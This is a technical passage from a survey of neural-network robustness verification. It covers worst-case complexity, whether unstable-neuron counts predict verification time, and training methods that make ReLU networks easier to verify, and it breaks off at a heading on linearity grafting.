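*Clip-and-Verify* gives a running time of Ω(2^U) for U unstable neurons, meaning at least a constant times 2^U. This is the worst case for methods that fix phases one by one, so particular problems or other algorithms may take less time.

The worst case is easy to construct from the small network. On the square, its first two neurons satisfy

a1 + a2 − x1 = max(|x1|, |x2|) ≤ 1

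Separate triangles for z1 and z2 give an upper bound of 2, and the verifier has to split both neurons to lower it to 1. Now take K copies with separate inputs and let the margin be

K + 0.5 − (sum of the K maxima)

The true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust. But the bound is −0.5 or less in any case where at least one copy is not fully split. The verifier can therefore close a case only after fixing all 2K neurons, and since U = 2K, it must close 2^U cases, which is 1,048,576 for ten copies.

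Because the copies share no inputs, a different algorithm could bound each one separately with four cases, or 40 cases for ten copies. The joint relaxation of z1 and z2 gives each maximum an upper bound of 1 without any split. So the problem itself is easy, and the exponential number of cases here comes from combining a weak relaxation with a search over phases.

Nobody has proved that every algorithm needs 2^U steps in the worst case. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP.

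### Few inputs do not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable

If the number of inputs is small, a verifier can list the activation regions themselves. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm for a network with ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons:

1. Start with the whole input space as a single region.
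2. In each region, write the next layer's preactivations as affine functions of the input, and list the cells into which their hyperplanes divide the space.
3. Use a linear program to test which cells overlap the region, and store each overlap as a new region with its own affine formula.
4. After the last hidden layer, minimize the margin in each region with one more linear program, restricted to the permitted inputs.

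The running time is about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial. With d and ℓ fixed, this is polynomial in the size of the network, regardless of how many neurons are unstable. But the exponent grows quickly with d and ℓ. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51. That is less than the 2^300 ≈ 10^90 combinations of phases, but still infeasible.

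A running time of f(d) · N^c would be much better, because d would no longer appear in the exponent of the network's size. Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that this is impossible by showing that the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on form a hierarchy above FPT, the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. If a W[1]-hard problem were in FPT, all of W[1] would be, including Clique, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all connected to each other. The obvious algorithm for Clique tries all sets of k vertices, which takes about n^k time for a graph with n vertices.

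For one hidden layer, the proof turns a version of Clique, in which the vertices have k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each, into a network with only k inputs. Input x_c selects the vertex of colour c. Each vertex gets an integer from a set in which all sums of two numbers are different, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. If the first colour has vertices 1 and 2 and the second has 4 and 8, the possible sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10, so a sum of 6 can only come from the pair 2 and 4.

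The network then sums two kinds of narrow spikes of height 1, each built from three ReLUs. Each vertex has a spike that peaks when an input x_c equals that vertex's integer. Each edge has a spike that peaks when the sum of a pair of inputs corresponds to that edge. With k colours there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a suitable clique, and otherwise stays at least 1 below this. For k = 3, the maximum is 6 with such a clique and at most 5 without one.

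Froese and colleagues state this result for inputs that range over the whole space, but all the spikes lie in a bounded area, so the same construction works on a sufficiently large L_∞ ball. Deeper networks can encode logical formulas with more alternations between "and" and "or", which is why the problem moves to higher levels of the W-hierarchy as ℓ grows. If d is fixed and depth is the parameter, the problem is hard for every level W[t].

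### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Froese and colleagues call the enumeration of regions "essentially optimal". They argue that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm runs in time f(d) · N^o(d), where o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d. ETH is the hypothesis that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0.

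The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a faster algorithm on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, with a proof in the proof checker Lean. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. For every c > 0 it is smaller than cn once n is large enough, but it is still larger than n^0.99, for example.

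The reductions above remain valid, since they only translate one problem into another. What changes is what follows from them.

| Statement about verification | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial algorithm | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| No f(d) · N^c algorithm | FPT ≠ W[1] | unaffected |
| No f(d) · N^o(d) algorithm | ETH | needs a new assumption |
| No 2^o(U) · N^c algorithm | ETH | needs a new assumption |

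One reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] was that ETH implied it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) explains that a class called M[1] lies between FPT and W[1], and that FPT ≠ M[1] is equivalent to a version of ETH, so it fails along with ETH. But W[1] may be larger than M[1], and the new algorithms do not put Clique in FPT. FPT ≠ W[1] therefore remains open and plausible, and Molter uses it to recover many lower bounds that used to depend on ETH.

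It does not directly recover the N^o(d) bound of Froese and colleagues. To recover it, one can assume that Clique itself has no f(k) · n^o(k) algorithm. This follows from the k × k Clique Hypothesis, which Stefan Szeider proposed a few days after the refutation. The hypothesis is that, in a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid, finding a clique with one vertex from each row takes more than 2^o(k log k) steps. The network of Froese and colleagues has about as many inputs as the clique has vertices, so the bound carries over. The new hypothesis has had much less scrutiny than ETH had. A faster algorithm for k-clique from November 2026 does not refute the new hypothesis, since according to Brunner and colleagues it improves only a constant in the exponent.

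The bound in U comes from the 3-SAT construction, which uses at most m + 2n + 1 unstable neurons. Under ETH, a verifier with a running time of 2^o(U) · N^c would have solved 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allowed. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which allows slightly faster algorithms than ETH did but none with an exponent of n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Their general theorem about reductions applies to this construction. If the older hypothesis is true, no verifier runs in time 2^(O(U^(1−ε))) · N^c, which rules out an exponent of U^0.99 but not one of U/log U.

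None of this gives a faster verifier. The refutation removed a reason to think that enumerating regions is optimal and that brute force over phases is close to optimal, but it provided no better algorithm for either, and both claims may still be true.

### Why problems of practical size are unaffected

The version of OpenAI's new 3-SAT algorithm with the best proven running time would be no faster than exhaustive search on a verification problem of any practical size translated into 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this version tries every assignment on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 decimal digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81.

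Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculated when the proof guarantees fewer than 2^n steps. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, this happens only if the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. The threshold is higher than Szeider's because an algorithm can stop being an exhaustive search at input sizes far below those where anyone can prove it is faster than one. Both calculations cover OpenAI's algorithm but not Anthropic's.

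## Whether the number of unstable neurons predicts verification time, and what determines it

A common claim is that the number of unstable neurons, not the size of the network, determines how long exact verification takes. This is roughly true in the worst case. *Clip-and-Verify* notes that each ReLU a verifier proves stable halves the maximum number of cases it may have to examine.

Real problems rarely come close to the worst case. Two of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified have the same architecture, but one has 121 possibly unstable neurons on average and the other has 546. Their worst cases differ by a factor of about 10^128, but their average verification times differ by a factor of 39, so only measurements can show how well the count predicts the time.

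### Five MNIST networks at the same radius

The table gives averages per test image at ε = 0.1. CNN_A is a small convolutional network and CNN_B is a large one. MLP_A has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and MLP_B has two of 200 each. The prefix gives the training method. "Adv" means adversarial training, "LP_d" means certified training with a bound from a linear program, and "SDP_d" means certified training with a bound from a semidefinite program. "Labels eliminated" counts the labels that the bounds rule out before the search starts.

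| Network | Possibly unstable | All neurons | Labels eliminated | Mean nodes | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-MLP_B | 55 | 400 | 4.77 | 87 | 3.69 s |
| LP_d-CNN_A | 121 | 4,804 | 6.57 | 1.9 | 3.52 s |
| SDP_d-MLP_A | 298 | 500 | 0 | 4,641 | 312.43 s |
| LP_d-CNN_B | 312 | 48,064 | 6.87 | 8.2 | 46.33 s |
| Adv-CNN_A | 546 | 4,804 | 3.14 | 750 | 135.74 s |

Network size alone is a poor predictor of verification time. The network that took longest to verify has 500 neurons, while one with about 48,000 neurons took about a seventh as long.

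The two CNN_A networks are the best evidence for the claim. They differ only in their weights, and the one with 4.5 times as many possibly unstable neurons took 39 times as long to verify. But training also changed how many labels the bounds eliminated, and they eliminated only half as many in the slower network.

SDP_d-MLP_A and LP_d-CNN_B are evidence against the number of unstable neurons as a predictor of verification time. Their counts are within 5% of each other, but their mean times differ by a factor of nearly seven. The difference would be larger without a time limit, because the solver reached its limit of 1,200 seconds on 16% of the images for SDP_d-MLP_A. These images account for about 200 seconds of that network's mean of 312.

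Tjeng and colleagues conclude that verification time depends on both the number of possibly unstable neurons and the number of labels left to consider. For SDP_d-MLP_A the solver had to consider all nine wrong labels, compared with about two for LP_d-CNN_B. The number of labels left depends in turn on the unstable neurons, because relaxation error at these neurons loosens the bounds on the logits, and loose bounds eliminate few labels.

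The work is also uneven across images, which these averages don't show. For every network except SDP_d-MLP_A, the solver settled at least half of the images without branching. On Adv-MLP_B, it needed at most three nodes for 95% of the images, but 103,481 for the hardest one.

### Six more networks

Tjeng and colleagues give the same figures for six other networks. Four networks in the full set share the CNN_A architecture and the same certified training method, but each was trained for a different radius. Images counted as "not robust" include those the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

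| ε | Possibly unstable | Not robust | Mean nodes | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 4.38% | 1.9 | 3.52 s |
| 0.2 | 116 | 10.68% | 15.7 | 7.32 s |
| 0.3 | 151 | 25.79% | 31.6 | 5.13 s |
| 0.4 | 173 | 48.98% | 57.3 | 5.07 s |

The network with the fewest possibly unstable neurons took the longest to verify. The number of nodes rose steadily with the perturbation radius, even where the number of possibly unstable neurons fell.

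A residual network for CIFAR-10 is the largest exception to the claim that verification time rises with the number of unstable neurons. At ε = 8/255, 1,906 of its 107,496 neurons were possibly unstable, but verification took only 15.23 seconds on average. Adv-CNN_A had 546 possibly unstable neurons and took nine times as long. Part of the reason may be that the residual network misclassifies 73% of the test images, and a misclassified image is already a counterexample to robustness.

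Even so, the count predicts mean verification time better than the alternatives do. Across all eleven networks, the number of possibly unstable neurons has a rank correlation of 0.67 with mean time, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation is 0.25 for the total number of neurons and 0.15 for the number of labels left. It is only 0.05 for the percentage of possibly unstable neurons, which some papers report instead of the count. These values are imprecise because there are only eleven networks.

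### What the count leaves out

**Network size.** The total time is the time for the initial bounds plus the number of nodes times the time per node. A larger network takes longer to bound initially and longer to process at each node. Verifying LP_d-CNN_B took 46 seconds for about eight nodes, while verifying Adv-MLP_B took under four seconds for 87. Size therefore matters most on easy problems, where the search is short and bounding takes most of the time.

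Each possibly unstable neuron adds equally to the count, but a neuron whose bounds barely cross zero can add far less relaxation error than the others.

**Position in the network.** An error in an early layer loosens the bounds of every later layer, whereas an error in the last hidden layer affects only the logits. Position also affects how reliable the count of unstable neurons is. SDP_d-MLP_A has a single hidden layer, where interval bounds are exact, so practically all of the 298 neurons counted as unstable are unstable. LP_d-CNN_B has six hidden layers, and some of the 312 counted there may be stable neurons whose bounds are too loose to prove it.

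**The margin.** In the small network on the square of radius 1, suppose the correct class has a constant logit C instead of 0.75. The three neurons that affect the margin are unstable for every C, because their preactivations don't depend on C. The other logit is at most 0.5, but its upper bound at the root is 1.5.

| C | True minimum of m | Bound at the root | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 node |
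| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 7 nodes |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −1.05 | 1 node, then a counterexample at any corner |

The search is long only when the network is robust by a margin smaller than the relaxation error (here, when 0.5 < C ≤ 1.5). The number of unstable neurons determines how large the search can become in that case, but it can't be used to tell whether that case arises.

Verification time depends partly on whether a counterexample exists, because a verifier can stop at the first one it finds, whereas a proof has to cover the whole ball. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists times for individual problems on fully connected MNIST networks. On twelve consecutive problems, the verifier MN-BaB took 0.21 and 0.29 seconds for the two that had counterexamples, and between 0.25 and 112 seconds to prove each of the other ten.

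A network that is not robust can be quick to verify even if it has many unstable neurons. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) attributes the short verification times of an adversarially trained network to the verifier soon finding that many of the properties were false. An average time that includes both proofs and counterexamples can therefore make such a network look easy to prove robust.

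Counterexamples can be hard to find, though. Tjeng and colleagues' attack missed about 6% of the non-robust images for LP_d-CNN_A at ε = 0.1, and about 20% for the version at ε = 0.4. It failed most often when the nearest adversarial example was almost ε away from the image. When the attack fails, the verifier has to find the counterexample during its search, so the order of the search matters. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* warns that a search that always follows the most suspicious branch can get stuck there and miss counterexamples elsewhere.

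Verification time depends partly on the verifier. In the 2022 competition, one problem took MN-BaB 112 seconds and VeriNet 0.96 seconds. Both tools were given the same network and the same input ball, so the unstable neurons were the same.

### Sparse weights

Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many weights in SDP_d-MLP_A, the slowest of the five networks, were close to zero. They set the smallest ones to exactly zero and scaled up the rest to keep the sum of the absolute weights in each layer the same.

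| Weights removed, hidden layer | Weights removed, output layer | Test error | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.18% | 312.4 s | 16.45% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.22% | 196.0 s | 10.65% |
| 80% | 25% | 4.22% | 69.7 s | 3.23% |
| 90% | 25% | 4.93% | 22.2 s | 0.79% |

Verification became 14 times faster while the number of neurons stayed the same. A drop in the number of unstable neurons probably does not explain most of the speed-up. On an L_∞ ball, the range of a first-layer neuron has width 2ε‖w‖_1 before clipping, so the rescaling left the ranges about as wide on average. Tjeng and colleagues had expected a speed-up because the integer program becomes smaller and no longer has the mix of very small and large coefficients that causes numerical trouble for solvers. They give no counts of unstable neurons for the sparse versions, so the explanation remains uncertain.

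The change also made the network less robust. The solver found adversarial examples for 18.0% of the images on the sparsest network, compared with 14.4% on the original. Removing 80% of the hidden layer's weights seems the better compromise, since the test error barely changed and verification was still more than four times faster.

Badilla and colleagues similarly found that bounds were faster to compute with stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, and with more pruning afterwards. The speedup was larger for integer programs than for linear ones.

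### Predicting timeouts with current verifiers

The figures from Tjeng and colleagues date from 2017 to 2019 and come from one integer-programming verifier. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) tested whether the count predicts verification time for three branch-and-bound verifiers: α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval. They ran 11 benchmarks with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. The table shows four of these benchmarks; the average times are for α,β-CROWN and include timeouts.

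| Benchmark | Training | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | ordinary | 868 of 960 | 118 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | certified | 918 of 929 | 6 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | ordinary | 193 of 500 | 372 s |
| TinyImageNet, medium residual | adversarial and certified | 421 of 500 | 105 s |

Network size still predicts verification time poorly. The fully connected network has only 500 hidden neurons, yet it took longer per problem than the TinyImageNet network. The TinyImageNet problems were also harder, because they excluded every image that an attack or a bounded verifier could settle.

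Every ten seconds during a run, a statistical model predicted whether the verifier would reach the time limit. The model, a random forest of 200 decision trees, used two kinds of information:

- fixed quantities, such as the number of possibly unstable neurons, the margin at the unperturbed image, the margin at the best point an attack had found, and the initial bounds
- quantities that change during the search, such as the number of branches, the depth of the tree and the current bound

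The model correctly flagged 84% of the timeouts and wrongly flagged 5% of the solvable problems. Stopping the flagged runs early cut the total time by 64% and lost almost no solved problems.

Kaulen and colleagues then measured how much each quantity contributed, by attributing each prediction to its inputs and by leaving out one input at a time. The number of branches and related features of the search tree mattered most. For α,β-CROWN, the current lower bound was also among the most useful. The number of possibly unstable neurons was only of minor importance. They suggest this is because the count limits the depth of the complete tree, and no verifier could explore that whole tree in 600 seconds.

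The ranking changed when α,β-CROWN used integer programming on the two small fully connected MNIST networks, where the initial bounds and the attack's margin were the most important inputs. Without the attack's margin, the method took longer and solved fewer problems. This fits the results for the small network with different values of C, where the margin and the bound at the root determined how much work was left.

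The result is compatible with the correlation across Tjeng and colleagues' networks. Kaulen and colleagues trained separate models for each benchmark, which usually had one network and one radius, so the number of unstable neurons could only help distinguish between images. They also evaluated only problems that were still running after ten seconds, when the state of the search may already reflect much of what the count would have predicted. The count may therefore be useful for comparing networks even if it is nearly useless for comparing hard images on the same network.

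Predicting the running time was harder than predicting timeouts. After ten seconds of running α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.95 on the network with five layers of 100 neurons but 0.59 on the small CIFAR-10 network. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, concludes that precise prediction for new problems seems impossible and states that nobody knows what makes some problems harder than others.

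### How the count grows with the radius

On a fixed network, the number of unstable neurons never falls as the perturbation ball grows, but it can rise unevenly. Tjeng and colleagues found that the count for LP_d-CNN_A, which was optimized for ε = 0.1, rose sharply once ε passed 0.102, while the counts for Adv-MLP_B and SDP_d-MLP_A showed no such jump. Certified training had probably kept many of LP_d-CNN_A's preactivations just clear of zero at the training radius, but not at slightly larger radii. The count at the training radius can therefore be a poor estimate of the count for a slightly larger ball.

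Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, studied how each step affects a bounded verifier. Their neighbourhoods contain the images produced by changing a property such as brightness, contrast or hue by up to a chosen amount, called the diameter. They measured the strength of a proof as the lower bound on the correct logit minus the highest upper bound among the other logits.

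In their worked example, DeepPoly verifies a network with two inputs and three hidden layers on a square that grows from one corner. If the side of the square is δ, the proof strength is

- 2.8 up to δ = 1, while every neuron is stable
- 3.8 − δ from 1 to 2, after one neuron in the first layer becomes unstable
- 6.2 − 2.2δ from 2 to 2.5, after a neuron in the second layer also becomes unstable

The strength falls linearly between steps, and each step makes the line steeper. In a large network the steps are so close together that the short lines look like a smooth curve. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that an exponential function of the diameter fits this curve well for three bounded verifiers. The running time was nearly constant until the network or the neighbourhood was large enough to trigger extra refinement, and then it also grew roughly exponentially with the diameter. These are fits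 to measurements, and a different verifier could behave differently.

The small network shows why the number of steps is not enough to predict the loss. On an L_∞ ball of radius ε around (0.8, 0.4), z2 ranges from 0.4 − 2ε to 0.4 + 2ε, so it becomes unstable above ε = 0.2, as do w_2.5 above 0.3 and z1 above 0.6. The bound on m is exact while z2 is stable. Above ε = 0.2, the upper line for z2 allows a2 to be as large as ε + 0.2 at the corner (0.8 + ε, 0.4 + ε), where the true value of a2 is 0.4. The upper bound on w_2.5 is then 0.1 + 2ε.

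| ε | Unstable neurons that affect m | Proved bound on m | True minimum of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | none | 0.45 − ε | 0.45 − ε |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | z2 | 0.65 − 2ε | 0.45 − ε |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | z2, w_2.5 | 0.65 − 2ε | 0.45 − ε |
| 0.6 to 1 | z1, z2, w_2.5 | 0.65 − 2ε | 0.45 − ε |

The first step doubles the rate at which the bound falls, and the next two do not change that rate. At the corner where the bound on m is lowest, z1 and w_2.5 are at the top of their ranges, where the upper line is exact. Because of z2 alone, the verifier can prove robustness only up to ε = 0.325, while the true robust radius is 0.45.

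### How the data and the perturbation set affect the count

De Bartolomeis and colleagues wanted to explain why certified training usually gives less accurate classifiers than adversarial training. They suspected unstable neurons, because the relaxation is loose at these neurons and can extend across the true boundary between the classes. Training then penalizes the network for errors that no permitted perturbation can cause. They varied three properties of the task and counted the unstable neurons, those with bounds on both sides of zero, summed over all training epochs.

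Most of the experiments used artificial data in ten dimensions. The two classes lie on two spheres with the same centre, so the gap between the classes is the difference between the radii. The network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons.

- **Radius.** The count rose with the radius on the spheres and on CIFAR-10.
- **Gap between the classes.** Moving the spheres closer together raised the count. There is no matching experiment on CIFAR-10, because nobody can change the gap in a fixed set of photographs.
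- **Alignment.** Here the perturbation could move an input by up to ε along any one of k random perpendicular directions. With more directions, one of them is more likely to point close to the shortest path to the decision boundary. The count rose with k on both datasets.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues explain all three results by the shape of the boundary the network must learn. A small gap or a large radius leaves little room between the classes, so the network needs more linear pieces to separate them. The training points then lie close to many points where a neuron switches between active and inactive, and the perturbations cross these switching points. If no perturbation points towards the boundary, a boundary with fewer pieces is enough.

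Two of the three results also have a simpler explanation. A larger radius or a larger k only adds points to the perturbation set, so the number of unstable neurons in a fixed network cannot fall. In the first layer, for example, a neuron's preactivation can move by ε times the largest |w·d| over the permitted unit directions d, and adding directions cannot reduce this maximum. The experiment with the gap kept the perturbation set fixed and changed the data, so it is the clearest evidence that the task itself affects the number of unstable neurons.

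None of these experiments measured verification time or proved that unstable neurons cause the loss of accuracy. De Bartolomeis and colleagues point out that one cannot change the number of unstable neurons in a network while keeping everything else fixed. The same problem applies to the two CNN_A networks, because the training that changed their unstable neuron counts also changed their weights, bounds and margins.

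## Training networks to have fewer unstable neurons

Two networks with the same architecture can have very different numbers of unstable neurons, because the weights determine how close each preactivation comes to zero. Training can therefore make a network easier to verify. Several methods do this, but most reduce accuracy somewhat.

### A penalty on bounds with opposite signs

Xiao and colleagues add a term to the training loss for each neuron, based on the product of its lower and upper bounds, l and u. The product is positive when both bounds have the same sign, which means the neuron is stable, and negative when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which means it may be unstable. The obvious score is sign(l)·sign(u), which is 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for a possibly unstable one.

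Training can't use this score because gradient descent relies on the gradient to find small weight changes that lower the loss. The score stays constant until a bound crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, a neuron with lower bound l = −0.01 and upper bound 3 would become stable if l rose by 0.01, but the gradient of the score is still zero there.

Xiao and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute:

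penalty = −tanh(1 + l·u)

Since tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, the penalty is close to −1 for a clearly stable neuron and close to 1 for a clearly unstable one. The triangle relaxation of an unstable neuron has area −lu/2, so the penalty grows with the triangle's area.

The derivative of the penalty is −u·s with respect to l and −l·s with respect to u, where s = 1 − tanh²(1 + l·u). If the bounds could move freely, a descent step from l = −0.1 and u = 2 would raise l 20 times as much as it lowered u, pushing the neuron towards the nearer stable state, which here is always active. The table includes some neurons of the small network, with interval bounds on the square of radius 1.

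| Neuron | l | u | l·u | Penalty | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | −1.000 | below 0.001 |
| z4 | −3 | −1 | 3 | −0.999 | 0.001 |
| example | −0.1 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.664 | 0.559 |
| example | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| w_3.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 | −2.75 | 0.941 | 0.114 |
| z1 | −2 | 2 | −4 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| w_0 | −4 | 2 | −8 | 1.000 | below 0.001 |

The penalty's gradient is largest at l·u = −1. A neuron whose lower bound is far below zero and whose upper bound is far above it gets the full penalty but hardly any gradient.

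The penalty also depends on the scale of the weights. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. But bounds of −2 and 2 become −0.2 and 0.2, and the penalty falls from 0.995 to −0.744, although the neuron is as unstable as before. A lower penalty therefore doesn't guarantee fewer unstable neurons, and checking for an improvement requires counting them after training.

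The weights change at every training step, so the bounds have to be recomputed each time. Linear programs would be far too slow, so Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which is fast and lets gradients pass through. Because the intervals are loose, the penalty also falls on some stable neurons, such as w_0, and this restricts the network for no benefit.

Training with tighter intervals usually left fewer possibly unstable neurons. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, there were 198 without any penalty, 217 with naive intervals and 108 with improved intervals. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, naive intervals left 170 and improved intervals left 234.

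### Results of the penalty

The table compares networks trained with and without the penalty, using improved intervals. The verifier is from Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. "Under attack" means accuracy against a 40-step gradient attack.

| Task | Possibly unstable | Solve time | Test accuracy | Under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 98.94 → 98.68% | 95.12 → 95.13% | 91.58 → 94.33% |
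| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 98.40 → 98.10% | 93.14 → 93.14% | 86.45 → 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 97.75 → 97.33% | 91.64 → 92.05% | 77.99 → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 64.64 → 61.12% | 51.58 → 49.92% | 45.53 → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 50.69 → 40.45% | 31.28 → 26.78% | 7.09 → 20.27% |

On MNIST, the penalty made solving 4 to 13 times faster and lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At ε = 0.1, a penalty about four times as heavy left 16% as many unstable neurons as training with no penalty, made verification 65 times faster, and lowered test accuracy by one percentage point.

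In the last row, the share of images proved robust nearly tripled even though accuracy under attack fell. This happened because an image counts as proved only if the verifier finishes in time. The verifier ran out of time on 26.4% of the images without the penalty, but on only 2.5% with it.

The true share of robust images is between 7.09% and 31.28% for the network without the penalty, and between 20.27% and 22.74% for the network with it. So the penalty may have made the network less robust, even though the verifier could prove robustness for more images. For the penalized network, the robust share estimated from the attack was also at least four percentage points too high, since the verifier found counterexamples that the attack had missed.

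The same reasoning applies to MNIST at ε = 0.1. The true share is between 91.58% and 94.45% without the penalty and between 94.33% and 94.38% with it, so robustness itself can hardly have improved.

The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is plausible because only 54 of the network's 6,244 neurons can change phase within a typical ball, which makes the network close to affine around each image. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than that.

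### Separating sparse weights from stable neurons

Both networks in each row of that table already had sparse weights. Xiao and colleagues added their techniques one at a time on MNIST at ε = 0.1, which helps separate their effects. Build time is the time taken to compute bounds and set up the integer program.

| Training | Possibly unstable | Build time | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
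| + L_1 penalty on the weights | 505 | 79 s | 22.0 s |
| + weights below 0.001 set to zero | 503 | 19 s | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 278 | 9.6 s | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 101 | 5.0 s | 0.49 s |

The clearest evidence about sparsity comes from setting small weights to zero. This hardly changed the number of unstable neurons, but it nearly halved the solve time and cut the build time to a quarter.

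The L_1 penalty does not isolate the effect of sparsity, because it also removed two thirds of the unstable neurons. One reason is that a first-layer neuron's preactivation can move by up to ε‖w‖_1 on an L_∞ ball, so smaller weights narrow its range. The fall in average time from 2,970 to 22 seconds also overstates the speedup. The verifier had an hour per image for the network in the first row but two minutes for the others, which capped their averages at 120 seconds.

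The stability penalty gave the largest speed-up among the steps with the same time limit. It reduced the number of unstable neurons by a factor of 2.8 and the solve time by a factor of 13. Sparse weights help on their own, but they don't explain most of the gain from the penalty.

A larger network trained with the penalty had only 120 possibly unstable neurons. Its verification problems took 0.27 seconds to solve on average but 157 seconds to build, so nearly all the time went into computing bounds.

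### Neuron behaviour consistency and other radii

The stability penalty uses bounds for one perturbation radius. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* argues that the bounds shift when the radius changes, so the network may no longer be easy to verify. A fixed network cannot have more unstable neurons on a smaller ball, so this concern matters mainly for larger balls. The number of unstable neurons in one of Tjeng and colleagues' networks did rise sharply just above its training radius.

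The proposed alternative needs no bounds. It compares the preactivations at a training image x with those at another point x′ in the ball, and rewards the network if they are similar:

1. Start from a random point x′ in the ball.
2. Move x′ in several gradient steps to make the similarity as low as possible, without leaving the ball.
3. For each hidden layer, compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors of preactivations, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.
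4. Add up the layers, with half as much weight for each next larger layer, and subtract a measure of how much the two outputs differ.
5. Change the weights to lower the classification loss and raise this total.

The method uses cosine similarity as a rough substitute for a count of equal signs, because the count would again have no useful gradient. In the small network, moving the input from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.8) changes the first-layer preactivations from (1.2, 0.4, 3.8, −1.6) to (1.2, −0.4, 3.4, −1.2). z2 changes sign, but the similarity is still 0.98 because the larger preactivations dominate it. The method also checks only one point x′ at a time, so it can miss unstable neurons, whereas intervals can only overcount them.

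The networks in the next table were trained on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and verified with α,β-CROWN at three radii, with a time limit of 120 seconds. Each cell gives the share of images proved robust, with the share of stable neurons in brackets. The small network has about 0.17 million parameters and the large one 1.9 million.

| Network | ε | Adversarial training | Stability penalty | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
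| Small | 0.1 | 93.0% (81.5%) | 96.9% (65.9%) | 97.0% (86.6%) |
| Small | 0.2 | 71.3% (66.1%) | 71.8% (20.5%) | 91.8% (68.0%) |
| Small | 0.3 | 8.2% (37.2%) | 3.9% (1.4%) | 47.4% (53.9%) |
| Large | 0.1 | 87.8% (69.3%) | 86.0% (48.4%) | 96.6% (92.1%) |
| Large | 0.2 | 0.2% (10.0%) | 1.5% (4.3%) | 46.3% (68.7%) |
| Large | 0.3 | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (52.5%) |

Consistency training did best or tied for best in every row, and its test accuracy was at most about half a point lower than that of the other methods. At ε = 0.3, however, no image could be proved robust on the large network, even with 52.5% of its neurons stable.

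These results are weak evidence for the objection about the radius. The stability penalty did worst at 0.3, the radius used in training, where it should have done best. Xiao and colleagues got far better results at that radius on what appears to be the same small architecture. Only 102 of their network's 4,804 neurons were possibly unstable, and the verifier proved 80.68% of the images robust within the same time limit. They had also made the weights sparse, pruned ReLUs and tuned the penalty's weight, which may explain the difference. The comparison therefore probably understates what the penalty can do.

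Using both methods raised the share of images proved robust on the small network at ε = 0.3 from 3.9% to 79.0%, but test accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.4%. On the large network at ε = 0.2, 88.5% of the images were proved robust with both methods, and test accuracy fell by only half a point.

The comparison on CIFAR-10 is fairer because it matches the networks by test accuracy. At 2/255, consistency training gave the highest proved share in every accuracy range, and up to 80.1% of the neurons in the largest network were stable.

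### Linearity grafting

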